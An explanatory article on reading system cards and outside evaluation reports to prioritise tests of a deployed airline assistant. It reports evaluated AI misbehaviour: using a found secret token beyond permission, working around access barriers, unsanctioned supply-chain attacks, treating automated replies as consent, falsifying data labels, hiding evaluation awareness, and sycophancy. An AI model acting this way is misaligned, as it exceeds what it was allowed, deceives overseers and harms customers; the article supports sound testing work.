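# Using published model evaluation reports to choose which weaknesses to test in a deployed model

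## The documents, the deployed system and the argument that links them

Companies that develop large AI models usually publish a document with each new model, describing its intended uses, test results and known limits. Government institutes, research groups and other outside bodies publish evaluations of the same models. People testing a product built on one of these models can use both kinds of document to decide where to look first. This saves time, but it relies on several assumptions about how information about a model applies to a deployed product.

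Suppose an airline runs a customer-service assistant on its website that answers questions about fares and baggage and can change bookings. It runs on a language model that the airline pays a developer to access. A tester on the airline's staff has two weeks to look for failures and two documents to work from: the developer's system card, which is about two hundred pages long, and one evaluation by an outside institute. The tester could easily think of a hundred tests but has time for perhaps a dozen careful ones.

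### The model and what surrounds it

A *model* is a trained network. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the program that uses them to turn an input into an output. The airline never handles its model's weights, because the model runs on the developer's servers.

A *model family* is the set of models from one developer that share a lineage. It includes different sizes, successive versions, fine-tuned variants (models with extra training for a narrower job) and variants with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes that model as the latest in the Sonnet family and an upgrade to Sonnet 4.6. An airline that moved its assistant from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 would be using a different model from the same family.

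A *checkpoint* is one saved state of a model's weights. Developers save many during training, and the one they evaluate may differ from the one they release. The airline's assistant runs on one checkpoint; the outside institute may have tested a different one a month before release.

The *configuration* is everything around the weights that shapes the model's behaviour. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message), the tools, the filters, the settings and any scaffold, which is software that calls the model repeatedly, splits up tasks or gives the model tools. The airline's configuration consists of a page of fare rules, a tool that changes bookings and a filter that blocks credit card numbers. A *deployment* is a particular product or service in use, including its model, configuration and users. The airline's deployment is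 the assistant on its website and the customers who use it.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The airline's tester would look for one that has the model act as an airline agent, and one exists. dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025), a blog post, quotes Anthropic's launch announcement on one of its tasks. A customer wants to modify a basic economy booking, the airline does not allow changes to that class of ticket, and the expected answer is a refusal. Claude Opus 4.5 found a legitimate way to make the change, by upgrading the cabin first and then modifying the flights. A scoring rule that accepts only a refusal would count this as an error.

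The *failure rate* is the share of trials, drawn from a stated set of inputs, in which the model fails. A *weakness* is a kind of input or situation in which a model fails at a rate that matters for its use. A *stated weakness* is one named in a published report. If the assistant misquoted the baggage allowance in one of every twenty conversations in Portuguese, its failure rate on that set would be 5%, and an airline with many Brazilian customers would call that a weakness. One wrong answer would not be enough to establish a weakness or a flaw in the model.

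### Who writes each document, and what it describes

The model card came first. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model should come with a record of one or two pages. They complained that systematic errors came to light only after models were in use, when the people harmed reported them. For example, Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and her collaborators went on to document disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. What documentation existed at the time gave buyers little warning of such errors. The card was meant to clarify a model's intended uses and discourage unsuitable ones.

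The original card has nine sections:

1. Model Details
2. Intended Use
3. Factors
4. Metrics
5. Evaluation Data
6. Training Data
7. Quantitative Analyses
8. Ethical Considerations
9. Caveats and Recommendations

Mitchell and colleagues wanted the quantitative results broken down by group and condition, with confidence intervals where possible, so that a good average could not hide a bad result for some users. Several of their prompts cover things a tester might ask. The developer gives the model's version under Model Details, partly so that readers can match known bugs to the right version. The developer then lists, under Factors, the conditions that could plausibly change performance and those actually evaluated, and explains any difference between the lists. Caveats and Recommendations includes the question of whether the results call for further testing.

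One of the paper's two worked examples is a card for a classifier that scores how toxic a comment is, and it shows why the version matters. Version 1 performed poorly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", as some users had already found. The developers then worked on the bias, and version 5 treated the terms more evenly. A tester who used version 1's results to choose tests for a product running version 5 would have looked for a problem that the developers had since reduced.

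Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of whoever creates it. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones, and they recommended using other checks as well, such as third-party audits.

A model card describes a model, and the system card began as an attempt to describe the larger system around it. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) proposed an overview of a system's components, how they interact and how the system uses data. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) explained the need with the example of image classifiers. These may all predict what is in a picture, but one system uses the prediction to flag harmful content and another to recommend posts, so a card for the classifier alone leaves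 out how its predictions are used. Meta's pilot card covered the ranking of the Instagram feed, and the company hoped that non-experts could follow it. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the software company Red Hat, makes the same point with the common comparison of a model to an engine, which goes nowhere without the rest of the car.

The developers of the most capable models have since used the name "system card" for a rather different document, the long report they publish at release, which covers safeguards and safety tests as well as the model's abilities. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* credits both model cards and system cards as inspiration, and describes protections around the image model, such as classifiers on incoming prompts, as well as inside it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more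 than two hundred pages, compared with one or two for the original model card. Fable and Mythos have the same weights, but Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic states throughout which of the two it tested. It also reports a test of the model inside claude.ai, its chat product, where safety instructions in the system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests.

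A system card can contain evidence about a served product, and also a good deal of evidence about the bare model. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran its main set of difficult safety conversations without system-level safeguards, and warned that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. Within four weeks of publishing the card, OpenAI had corrected Astra's results on a health benchmark after finding a misconfiguration, and had added appendices on two sibling models and on an agent product that Astra powers. Because a card can change like this, it would help the airline's tester to record the date of the copy in use.

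A document's title is a poor guide to its contents. In the changelog to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic records replacing "model card" with "system card" on one page, then a few lines later refers to the Opus 4.5 "model card". Google mostly publishes model cards, as Sidhpurwala and colleagues note, while Microsoft issues "Transparency Notes" for its Copilot products that serve the same purpose as a system card.

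A third-party evaluation report is a published account of tests run by a body other than the developer. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, gave the usual argument for such work at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. She said that companies otherwise write their own tests and grade themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, says outsiders can confirm a developer's claims, add an independent method and supply expertise the developer lacks. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published a recent example, an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, on 28 September 2026. The institute found that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach a target through software it depends on) more often than earlier OpenAI models.

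Outside evaluators usually test a model, and not always in the form that customers get. UK AISI switched off a model's cyber filters for one test this summer, according to OpenAI, and Anthropic gives external evaluators versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 paper on third-party assessment, finds that the results of outside evaluations appear most commonly in developers' system cards and related publications, often with little detail on method and sometimes without the evaluator's name. The airline has a separate report, which is fairly unusual.

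None of these documents describes the airline's assistant. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) sort the existing formats by what each one documents. Model cards cover a model, Datasheets a dataset and BenchmarkCards a benchmark. FactSheets are supplier declarations about an AI service, which may combine several models. They seem to suit the airline, but their fields on customer workflows, usage data retention and service monitoring have no clear answer for a model considered apart from any deployment. Dhar and colleagues conclude that using FactSheets to report on general-purpose models would require separating evidence about the underlying model from properties of the service around it. They also want any outside risk assessment to name the evaluator and be tied to the model version tested.

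The airline's tester faces the same mismatch from the opposite position. The published evidence is about a model, but the tester is testing a service, so the tester has to work out what the evidence implies about that service.

### The argument for testing the listed weaknesses first

Sidhpurwala and colleagues describe a system card's section on limitations and known biases as perhaps the most actionable part for organisations that adopt a system, because it shows them where the system is weak and so where to add a guardrail or a human check. A tester can also use it to choose what to test first. For example, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is more willing than recent Claude models to follow a system prompt that asks it to assert something it knows to be false, when it judges the harm to be low. If the airline's assistant ran on Fable 5.1, the tester could add "No airline ever refunds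 a cancelled flight" to a test copy of the system prompt and see whether the assistant repeats the claim to a customer.

To put that test at the head of the queue, the tester has to accept five premises.

1. The weaknesses in the report are real weaknesses of the model that its authors tested. This would be false if a result came from chance or from a fault in the test set-up, like the misconfiguration behind OpenAI's first health scores for Astra.
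2. A weakness that the report names is a better bet than one that it omits. This would be false if the authors had concentrated on, say, biology and cyberattacks, and the assistant's worst habits concerned refund rules that nobody measured.
3. The scores reflect the weakness and not the form of the test. This would be false if the model lost its marks for good answers that the scoring rule did not allow for, such as the cabin upgrade.
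4. The weakness carries over to the version and setup in use. This would be false if the airline ran a later checkpoint without the problem, or if its own system prompt or filters suppressed the behaviour.
5. The weakness shows up in use often enough, or does enough damage when it does, to deserve a test. This would be false if the airline's customers hardly ever created the situation that triggers it and lost little when they did.

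The conclusion is that the tester should test the listed weaknesses first.

Four of the premises can be checked one weakness at a time: whether it is real, whether the score measured it, whether it is still present in the airline's assistant, and whether it matters there. A tester who accepted all four for the false refund claim would have a reason to test it at some point in the two weeks. The reason to test it *first* comes from premise 2, which compares the report's list with everything left off it. Being wrong about premise 2 is also a more serious mistake. If the assistant handles the false refund claim correctly, the tester loses a morning. If the weaknesses on the list are less worth testing than those left off it, all dozen tests may find real problems, and the assistant may still go live without a test for the failure that most customers will meet.

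## How model cards and outside evaluations state a weakness

Before the airline's tester can put the listed weaknesses first, someone has to make the list. The relevant sentences lie scattered through a system card, often next to results that the developer is pleased with, and some are much more use than others. Most of them are of one of these kinds:

- a low or falling score on a named test
- a gap between results under two conditions
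- a behaviour that somebody noticed in testing or internal use
- a use that the developer disclaims
- a decision about a risk threshold or a safeguard
- a caveat about the evaluation itself

### What a tester can do with each kind

Weaknesses stated as scores are the easiest to find. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives results on four versions of HealthBench, a public test of answers to health questions. Astra's lowest score is 36.6 out of 100, on the hard version, after an adjustment for the length of its answers. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 33.1. On disallowed requests that combine text and images, Astra did worse than Sol in the hate category, though OpenAI says the difference is not statistically significant. A low score gives the tester a subject, but the tester still has to write the questions. Passengers ask airlines whether they can fly a week after an operation, so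 the tester could write twenty questions like that and have a doctor mark the answers. The drop in the hate category could easily be chance, so it would be hard to justify using one of a dozen tests on it.

A gap between two conditions is more useful, because the tester then knows what to change. A weakness stated this way is a *known sensitivity*, meaning that the result changes with some condition, such as the language, the wording or the tools. OpenAI ran Astra on workplace tasks in browsers, email and similar applications, with and without a "confirmation policy", a set of instructions about when the model must stop and get the user's approval. Astra made unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of cases without the policy and 4.3% with it. For Sol, the same policy cut the rate from 38.0% to 7.4%. The airline's tester could run the same bookings with and without an instruction to confirm before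 charging the customer. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports another such gap by measuring the benefit of claude.ai's safety instructions against the API (the interface that other companies' software uses) with no system prompt.

Some reported differences are too small to use. Astra's rate for data exfiltration (sending data where it should not go) was 4.3% without the confirmation policy and 4.5% with it. OpenAI's table doesn't give the number of tasks, so a reader cannot tell whether that difference is just chance.

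When a developer describes a behaviour it noticed, a tester can rebuild the situation in which it occurred. OpenAI ran a *deployment simulation*, which replays earlier real conversations with a new model to estimate how often it will misbehave in use. It took 54,218 past tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra produce a new final turn for each. A monitoring model graded the results for severity. In one of the serious cases, a user had asked for help with duplicate notifications. Astra found a running service's secret token in that service's settings and used it to read Slack messages, although nobody in the conversation had explicitly allowed that. The airline's tester could give a test copy of the assistant a task that its own permissions do not cover, leave a second set of dummy credentials within reach, and count how often the assistant uses them.

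Disclaimed uses are harder to find in these documents than the intended-use section of the original model card would suggest. The developer of a general-purpose model would rule out few uses by name. The limits in the Astra card are mostly on what the model will do for particular groups of users. For users OpenAI knows or predicts to be under 18, for example, it trains the model not to engage in romantic roleplay or encourage age-restricted challenges. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives an example closer to a disclaimed use. It reports that OpenAI restricted the launch version to defensive security work, such as reviewing code for flaws, and blocked the creation of exploits for the time being.

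A developer can say that a model isn't intended for a use without having measured a failure in that use. The tester can check whether people will use the product that way anyway. OpenAI tested Astra's behaviour towards teenagers with its age protections in place, but an airline assistant may have no information showing that a passenger is fourteen and flying alone. The tester could play that passenger, mention the age only halfway through the conversation, and see how the assistant's responses change.

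A tester usually can't turn a decision about risk thresholds into a test. In its *Path to Astra* post, OpenAI says it placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity after the model found several flaws in hardened software and combined them. That finding has little relevance to an assistant that answers questions about baggage allowances. Anthropic judges the alignment risk of Claude Sonnet 5 (the risk that the model acts against its developer's or users' intentions) to be very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. A tester can't do much with that comparison unless it comes with a description of a behaviour. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes one risk judgement to its increased uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A judgement can change for that reason even if the model has not changed.

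The safeguards that follow from such decisions, however, can misfire. A passenger who asks how to pack virus samples for a hospital laboratory might set off a filter meant to block questions about bioweapons. If the airline's model has such a filter, asking it a handful of harmless questions close to the blocked subject would be an easy and sensible test.

Caveats about an evaluation mostly change how much weight to give another statement. In its revised card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the model's best single-agent score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, from 83.97% to 83.73% after finding three more answers that the model had reached by unintended means. A correction that small would not affect the airline's plans. Another caveat about the same model matters more. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model commented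 less than Opus 4.5 did on being tested, an apparent improvement. Anthropic adds that, on other evidence, Opus 4.6 can often tell a test from real use without saying so. This recognition, called *evaluation awareness*, is a reason to give less credit to good behaviour in a test.

A few caveats do lead to a test, because the developer says it saw something that it did not measure. OpenAI writes that its figures on agents contacting other agents exclude agents working for the same user in the same Codex set-up, although its staff saw such agents contact each other in internal testing. If the airline ran one agent for bookings and another for refunds, its tester would have a reason to check what they pass to each other.

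### Where the 2026 cards put the bad news

OpenAI begins the Astra card with seven points about the safety of the launch, only one of which reports that the model got worse at something. Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information when the model misbehaves. This is serious for OpenAI, which monitors that reasoning. The finding is of little use to the airline's tester, who will mostly be watching what the assistant does.

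Most of what the tester can use comes later, and OpenAI presents it as progress. The Respecting Warnings evaluation tests whether a model respects a barrier, such as an access-denied error, that it meets partway through an office task. Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. That is a large improvement, but Astra still failed about one time in five. The airline's assistant will meet such barriers every day, whenever a customer asks to change a ticket that cannot be changed.

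The deployment simulation is similar. OpenAI first reports severe misbehaviour, which is very rare. The monitor raised 34 flags at severity 3 or above for Astra (0.063% of tasks) and 73 for Sol. Flags at severity 1 or 2 were also less common for Astra than for Sol, but they still came up in 13.62% of Astra's tasks. OpenAI's examples of low-severity behaviour are overstating confidence and claiming success too readily. An assistant that wrongly tells a customer their flight has been changed would probably count as low severity on this scale, but it could leave the customer stranded at an airport. A tester who reads a card only for results that got worse will miss both of these. It is better to read the newest model's own failure rate in every comparison, including those where it does better.

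Results that got worse can take up very little space. OpenAI lists the categories in which Astra drew fewer flags, then ends the paragraph with one short sentence saying that flags for searching for credentials were more frequent. It gives no rate. A few paragraphs later, however, OpenAI describes four severe cases, including the one with the Slack token, in enough detail to imitate, giving the request and what the model did without permission in each. OpenAI warns that all this traffic came from its own engineers, so the results are a better guide to risk inside the company than outside it.

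Anthropic's cards also place weaknesses among successes. In its summary of Opus 5's safety results, Anthropic praises the model's rates of harmless responses and its low rate of needless refusals, then says that answers tend to be "lengthier and more detailed than is desirable in some harm-reduction contexts". Harm reduction means helping people who will take a risk anyway to take it more safely. The sentence includes no rate or specific contexts, but a tester could still use it. For example, they could ask the assistant about taking sleeping pills with wine on a night flight and check whether the answer is short and refers the passenger to a pharmacist.

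Sometimes a report presents a weakness as reassurance about risk. *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi's commentary on the Opus 5 card, relays Anthropic's explanation of why that model needs lighter biology safeguards than Fable. According to that explanation, Opus 5 wastes effort checking its own work and misjudges the scope of a task, so it over-engineers. These weaknesses are reassuring about bioweapons, but they could also lead an airline's booking assistant to propose a new itinerary to a customer who only asked for an aisle seat. The tester therefore cannot skip the risk chapters entirely, although most of their content is of no use for a booking assistant.

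### The terms on which outside evaluators work

Outside reports contain the same kinds of statement as model cards, but evaluators' working conditions vary widely and affect how reliable a result is.

Outside evaluators often have little time to test a model before its release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates models' biology capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra before its release. It got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), and reduced the scope of its assessment. SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations, which states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

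Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. For two of those days it could run large numbers of queries and read the model's chain of thought. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was under evaluation in about half of the samples. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. A low rate like this is therefore not a good reason for a tester to drop a test.

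Evaluators also differ in whether they test with the developer's safeguards on. Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attacks, left them on when it tested a checkpoint of Astra against prompt injections. These are malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. Gray Swan estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of fifteen attempts would succeed, compared with 27.0% for Sol. UK AISI switched Astra's cyber classifiers off to find out what the model itself would do, which shows how much the safeguards have to block. Gray Swan's setup is closer to what an airline's customers would use.

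Even tests by the same institute, such as UK AISI, can differ in their setup. OpenAI reports that in a test of Sol this year, UK AISI gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools. In UK AISI's September test of Astra, other language models simulated the result of every tool call. In its newest test, published on 1 December 2026, it kept the internet off and put models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra took control of the network in all 11 of its completed runs, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its runs.

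Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) goes through the long list of caveats that UK AISI attached to the score of 12 out of 12. The institute had disabled the safeguards, no security team was responding to the intrusion, and a misconfigured router let the models start with more access than intended. A company's security staff would want to know all of this, but it gives the airline's tester no test to run on a booking assistant.

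How a report describes a weakness can also depend on who controls the text. The evaluators who spoke to NPR said that no standards exist for how they work with developers, or for what a report must include or may omit. Some of them publish full reports on their own websites. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that the companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms. METR, a nonprofit that tests what models can do unaided, has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with the companies, though it takes no payment from them. Accenture, the consulting firm whose evaluators will have employee-like access at Anthropic, has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its tools to other firms. None of this shows that anyone has softened a finding. But if a report doesn't identify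 who could edit or block it, the tester should write "unknown" rather than assume that the evaluator had final control.

When a developer summarises an outside test in its own card, the tester should also look for the evaluator's version. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that the model attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 samples (12%) in UK AISI's simulations. The institute's own account, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), gives a figure of 29%. The two figures probably come from different rounds of testing, rather than from OpenAI shading the result. The card first came out on 3 September, the institute published its findings on 28 September, and Souly and colleagues write that they made the simulation more realistic after earlier testing. Even so, a test plan that used the card's figure would have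 been out of date.

### Turning a statement into a test lead

The finding "Astra ignored the barrier in 19% of runs" becomes a *test lead*, something the tester can act on, once the tester has written down how OpenAI got the number. Those details determine what to imitate and what to change. Nine fields are enough: model and checkpoint, configuration, safeguards, inputs, metric, number of trials, comparison model, who measured, and date.

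The table has two completed examples. The first column uses OpenAI's Respecting Warnings evaluation, and the second uses UK AISI's test. In that test, Souly and colleagues gave models a difficult cybersecurity exercise with a defined target and measured how often the models took unrequested action against outsiders. The figures given to one decimal place come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

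| Field | Working round a barrier | Acting outside the agreed scope |
|---|---|---|
| Model and checkpoint | GPT-6 Astra; checkpoint *blank* | GPT-6 Astra before release; checkpoint *blank* |
| Configuration | Professional work environments; run starts just after the model meets a barrier; maximum reasoning effort; system prompt *blank* | Simulated exercise with internet apparently available; most runs start from a summary of failed attempts; maximum reasoning effort; limit of 200 turns |
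| Safeguards | No system-level safeguards | Cyber classifiers off |
| Inputs | Tasks with access-denied errors, content-policy restrictions and similar barriers | 100 scenarios, written by a model to bring out the behaviour |
| Metric | Share of runs in which the model looked for a way round: 19% | Share of runs that reached the most severe unrequested action: 29.2% |
| Number of trials | *Blank* | Five runs per scenario, so about 500; exact count behind the 29.2% *blank* |
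| Comparison model | GPT-5.6 Sol: 64% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 6.3%; GPT-5.5: none, on fewer scenarios |
| Who measured | OpenAI | UK AISI |
| Date | Card of 3 September 2026; date of test *blank* | Published 28 September 2026; date of test *blank* |

Without the number of trials, the tester cannot tell how precise the 19% is. If OpenAI had done 100 runs, the true rate could plausibly be between about 13% and 28%. With 1,000 runs, the range would be about 17% to 22%. Without knowing the checkpoint, the tester also cannot tell whether the airline has the model that OpenAI tested, and needs to check this separately. The missing system prompt matters least, because the tester will use the airline's prompt anyway.

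A filled field can also be wrong. Two days after publishing the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected figures in three sections that had "Mythos" in place of "Fable". It also changed the reasoning effort behind Fable's best result on one benchmark from "max" to "high". The configuration field needs particular care. In one OpenAI test, a difficult cyber task contains a second, planted target that the model should leave alone. In the card, Sol attacks the planted target 55.4% of the time at maximum reasoning effort. In the launch post for Astra, OpenAI gives 48% for what appears to be the same test, but the sentence doesn't include an effort level. A tester who noted only "about half" would not know which set-up to copy.

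That test also shows why the comparison model needs its own field. Astra never attacked the planted target, so by OpenAI's measure it stays within its task far better than Sol. But when UK AISI gave both models hard cyber problems, Astra went outside the task more than four times as often as Sol. OpenAI cautions that its test covers just two planted services in unusually difficult challenges. UK AISI's scenarios had what looked like the open internet, and a history of failure that may have pushed the model to look elsewhere. It is not clear which of these differences reversed the order. A tester who had seen only one result could conclude that moving from Sol to Astra had reduced this problem or worsened it, depending on whether the result came from OpenAI or UK AISI.

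Souly and colleagues also give reasons to be careful with the 29.2%. They believe that the model's awareness of being in a simulation may have caused some of the behaviour, and they expect that OpenAI's safeguards would have blocked much of it. But some runs used up their budget before the model got any further, so the rate in these scenarios could have been higher with more time. Either way, the figure is not an estimate of how often Astra does this for ordinary customers.

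With the record filled in, the tester can write the airline's version. For the first lead, the booking tool in a test environment rejects a change to a basic economy ticket. The tester counts how often the assistant looks for a workaround, over perhaps fifty runs with different customers and reasons. The airline has to decide beforehand which workarounds count as failures, because it may accept a paid cabin upgrade but not a cancellation under a false medical excuse.

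For an airline, whose assistant has no reason to attack anything, the details of the second lead are more useful than the headline figure. When Souly and colleagues added a line stating that anything not listed was out of scope, attacks in the ten scenarios that had brought out the most misbehaviour fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The tester can make a similar comparison by running the assistant with and without a line in the system prompt such as "You may change only the booking that the customer has named." In those ten scenarios, Astra also asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs. It always got the same automated message, telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated that message as consent. An airline's systems also send automated messages, so the tester could have the assistant propose a change that costs £60, reply with an automatic "Thank you, we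 have received your message", and see whether it charges the card.

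## What it means when a report says nothing

The airline's tester can write a test lead only for a weakness somebody has reported. According to premise 2, a weakness included in the report is a better choice for testing than one left out. Whether that's true depends a lot on why the developer left a weakness out.

### Four reasons for silence

Suppose the tester suspects that the assistant gives way when a customer insists. A passenger with a non-refundable ticket writes "Your colleague promised me my money back", and the assistant agrees that a refund is on its way. The system card doesn't list this as a weakness. There are four possible explanations:

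- The developer tested for it and did not find it.
- The developer tested for it and did not publish the result.
- The developer knew that models can behave this way but never tested for it.
- Nobody at the developer had thought of it.

Of the four explanations, only a test that found nothing is good evidence that the model doesn't have the weakness. It is also the easiest to confirm, because a developer has good reason to publish a good score, and the tester can look for the test in the card. In each of the other three cases, the tester finds only that the topic is missing from a two-hundred-page document.

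### How much each kind of silence should change the tester's mind

Suppose that before opening the card, the tester guesses, perhaps from similar products, that there is a 30% chance the model gives in too often. Now imagine 1,000 such suspicions, 300 of them correct, and suppose the developer tested for all of them. Its tests have a *power* of 80%, meaning that they detect 80% of the weaknesses that exist. They also raise a false alarm in 5% of the cases where there is no weakness.

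The test detects 240 of the 300 real weaknesses and misses 60. Of the other 700 suspicions, it clears 665 and wrongly flags 35. That makes 725 clean results, and 60 of them (about 8%) hide a real weakness. So a clean result should lower the tester's estimate from 30% to 8%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

P(weakness | clean result) = (0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.70) ≈ 0.08

If the power were only 20%, the test would miss 240 of the 300 real weaknesses. There would be 905 clean results, and a clean result would lower the estimate only slightly, to 27%.

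A test's power to detect a weakness depends partly on the number of trials. If a model gives in during 1% of conversations, a developer who runs 20 conversations has an 18% chance of seeing it happen at least once. With 100 conversations, the chance is 63%. Both figures assume that the test conversations resemble real ones, which a tester usually can't check from the report.

If a developer withholds everything on a sensitive subject, whatever the results were, the tester learns nothing from the gap. But if a developer publishes its clean results and withholds the bad ones, a withheld result must be one of the 275 that the test flagged. Of those, 240 are real, so the estimate should rise to 87%.

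If the developer never tested for the weakness, the card would look the same whether or not the model had it, so the estimate stays at 30%. The estimate should arguably start higher in these cases, since a developer is unlikely to have trained a model out of a habit it never measured. But that would be a reason to be more suspicious before opening the card, not evidence from the card itself.

| Why the card lists no weakness | Estimate before | Estimate after |
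|---|---|---|
| Tested, not found, power 80% | 30% | 8% |
| Tested, not found, power 20% | 30% | 27% |
| Tested, withheld whatever the result | 30% | 30% |
| Tested, withheld because the result was bad | 30% | 87% |
| Never tested | 30% | 30% |
| Not yet conceived of | 30% | 30% |

The tester seldom knows which row applies and has to guess how likely the developer is to have tested for the weakness. Suppose the developer publishes every weakness it finds and uses the stronger test. Finding nothing in the card should lower the estimate to 11% if there was a 90% chance that the developer tested for this weakness, but only to 28% if there was a 10% chance. Developers of the most capable models put a lot of work into tests for biology and cyberattacks, so a card that lists no weakness in those areas is somewhat reassuring. They are very unlikely to have tested airline refunds, so a card that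 lists no weakness there is less reassuring.

On the same figures, a weakness that the developer found and published has an 87% chance of being real. This supports premise 2 only as a claim about which weaknesses are more likely to exist, and only if the tester thought the published and unlisted weaknesses were equally likely before reading the report. If an airline's staff have already seen the assistant promise a refund, that is better evidence than the weakness's absence from the card. The unlisted weakness may also affect far more customers, which is a reason to keep some tests for weaknesses that don't appear in any report.

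### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The updated model was noticeably *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. A tester relying on the model's published documentation would have had little warning of the sycophancy.

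The relevant documentation was OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card*, published in August 2024. It was a reasonably careful document. More than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, had tried to make the model misbehave. OpenAI concentrated on the new voice features, testing, for example, whether the model refused to identify people by their voices. It also reported tests of hacking, biological threats and political persuasion.

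The card included no test of sycophancy, meaning whether the model agreed with people too readily. The closest topic it covered was emotional reliance. OpenAI had noticed early users saying things to the model like "This is our last day together", and intended to study this further. OpenAI also described its models as deferential, but meant that they let users interrupt them.

Sycophancy in GPT-4o was mainly a known weakness that OpenAI never tested for. Sharma, Tong and co-authors had published *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* in October 2023. OpenAI writes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while" and that its guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. But none of its pre-deployment evaluations tracked it. The company was researching emotional reliance and mirroring, but had not yet made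 that work part of the release process.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But user approval may have been worse than useless as a test for sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers, and it had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal in the same update. If people tend to prefer a flatterer, a sycophantic model is more likely than a good one to win their approval, so that approval should make a tester slightly more suspicious.

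A few of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the user results were good, and later called this the wrong decision. People outside the company could not have known about the testers' doubts until OpenAI published its account.

A sycophancy test in the August 2024 system card might not have helped much either, because a tester in spring 2025 would have been using an eight-month-old document about an earlier checkpoint. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since its launch in May 2024, but it describes its safety testing in system cards only for big launches. It expected the April 2025 update to be fairly subtle, so it didn't announce the update proactively, and the release notes had too little information about the changes.

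After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and would explain known limitations when announcing smaller updates. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) lists sycophancy evaluations among the contents of OpenAI's GPT-5 system card of August 2025. Later cards may not include them, so a tester would need to check the card for the model in use. Even a good score might come from conversations about poems and business plans, which would be limited evidence of how the model responds to a passenger demanding a refund.

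### What audits of model documentation have found

Sycophancy was missing from one card, and several audits have tried to measure how much is missing from others, mostly on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In an early large audit, *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang and co-authors analysed about 32,000 cards from the site. Developers filled in the training section most often and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it predates almost every model a company would use today.

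Mamirov and colleagues' *Atlas* rated the coverage of 11 topics in each of 100 Hugging Face model cards as detailed, mentioned only, or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65% addressed safety evaluation, and about 60% addressed bias or uses the model was not meant for. About 20% addressed interpretability, meaning how far people can explain the model's workings. What developers wrote about safety or bias was often superficial.

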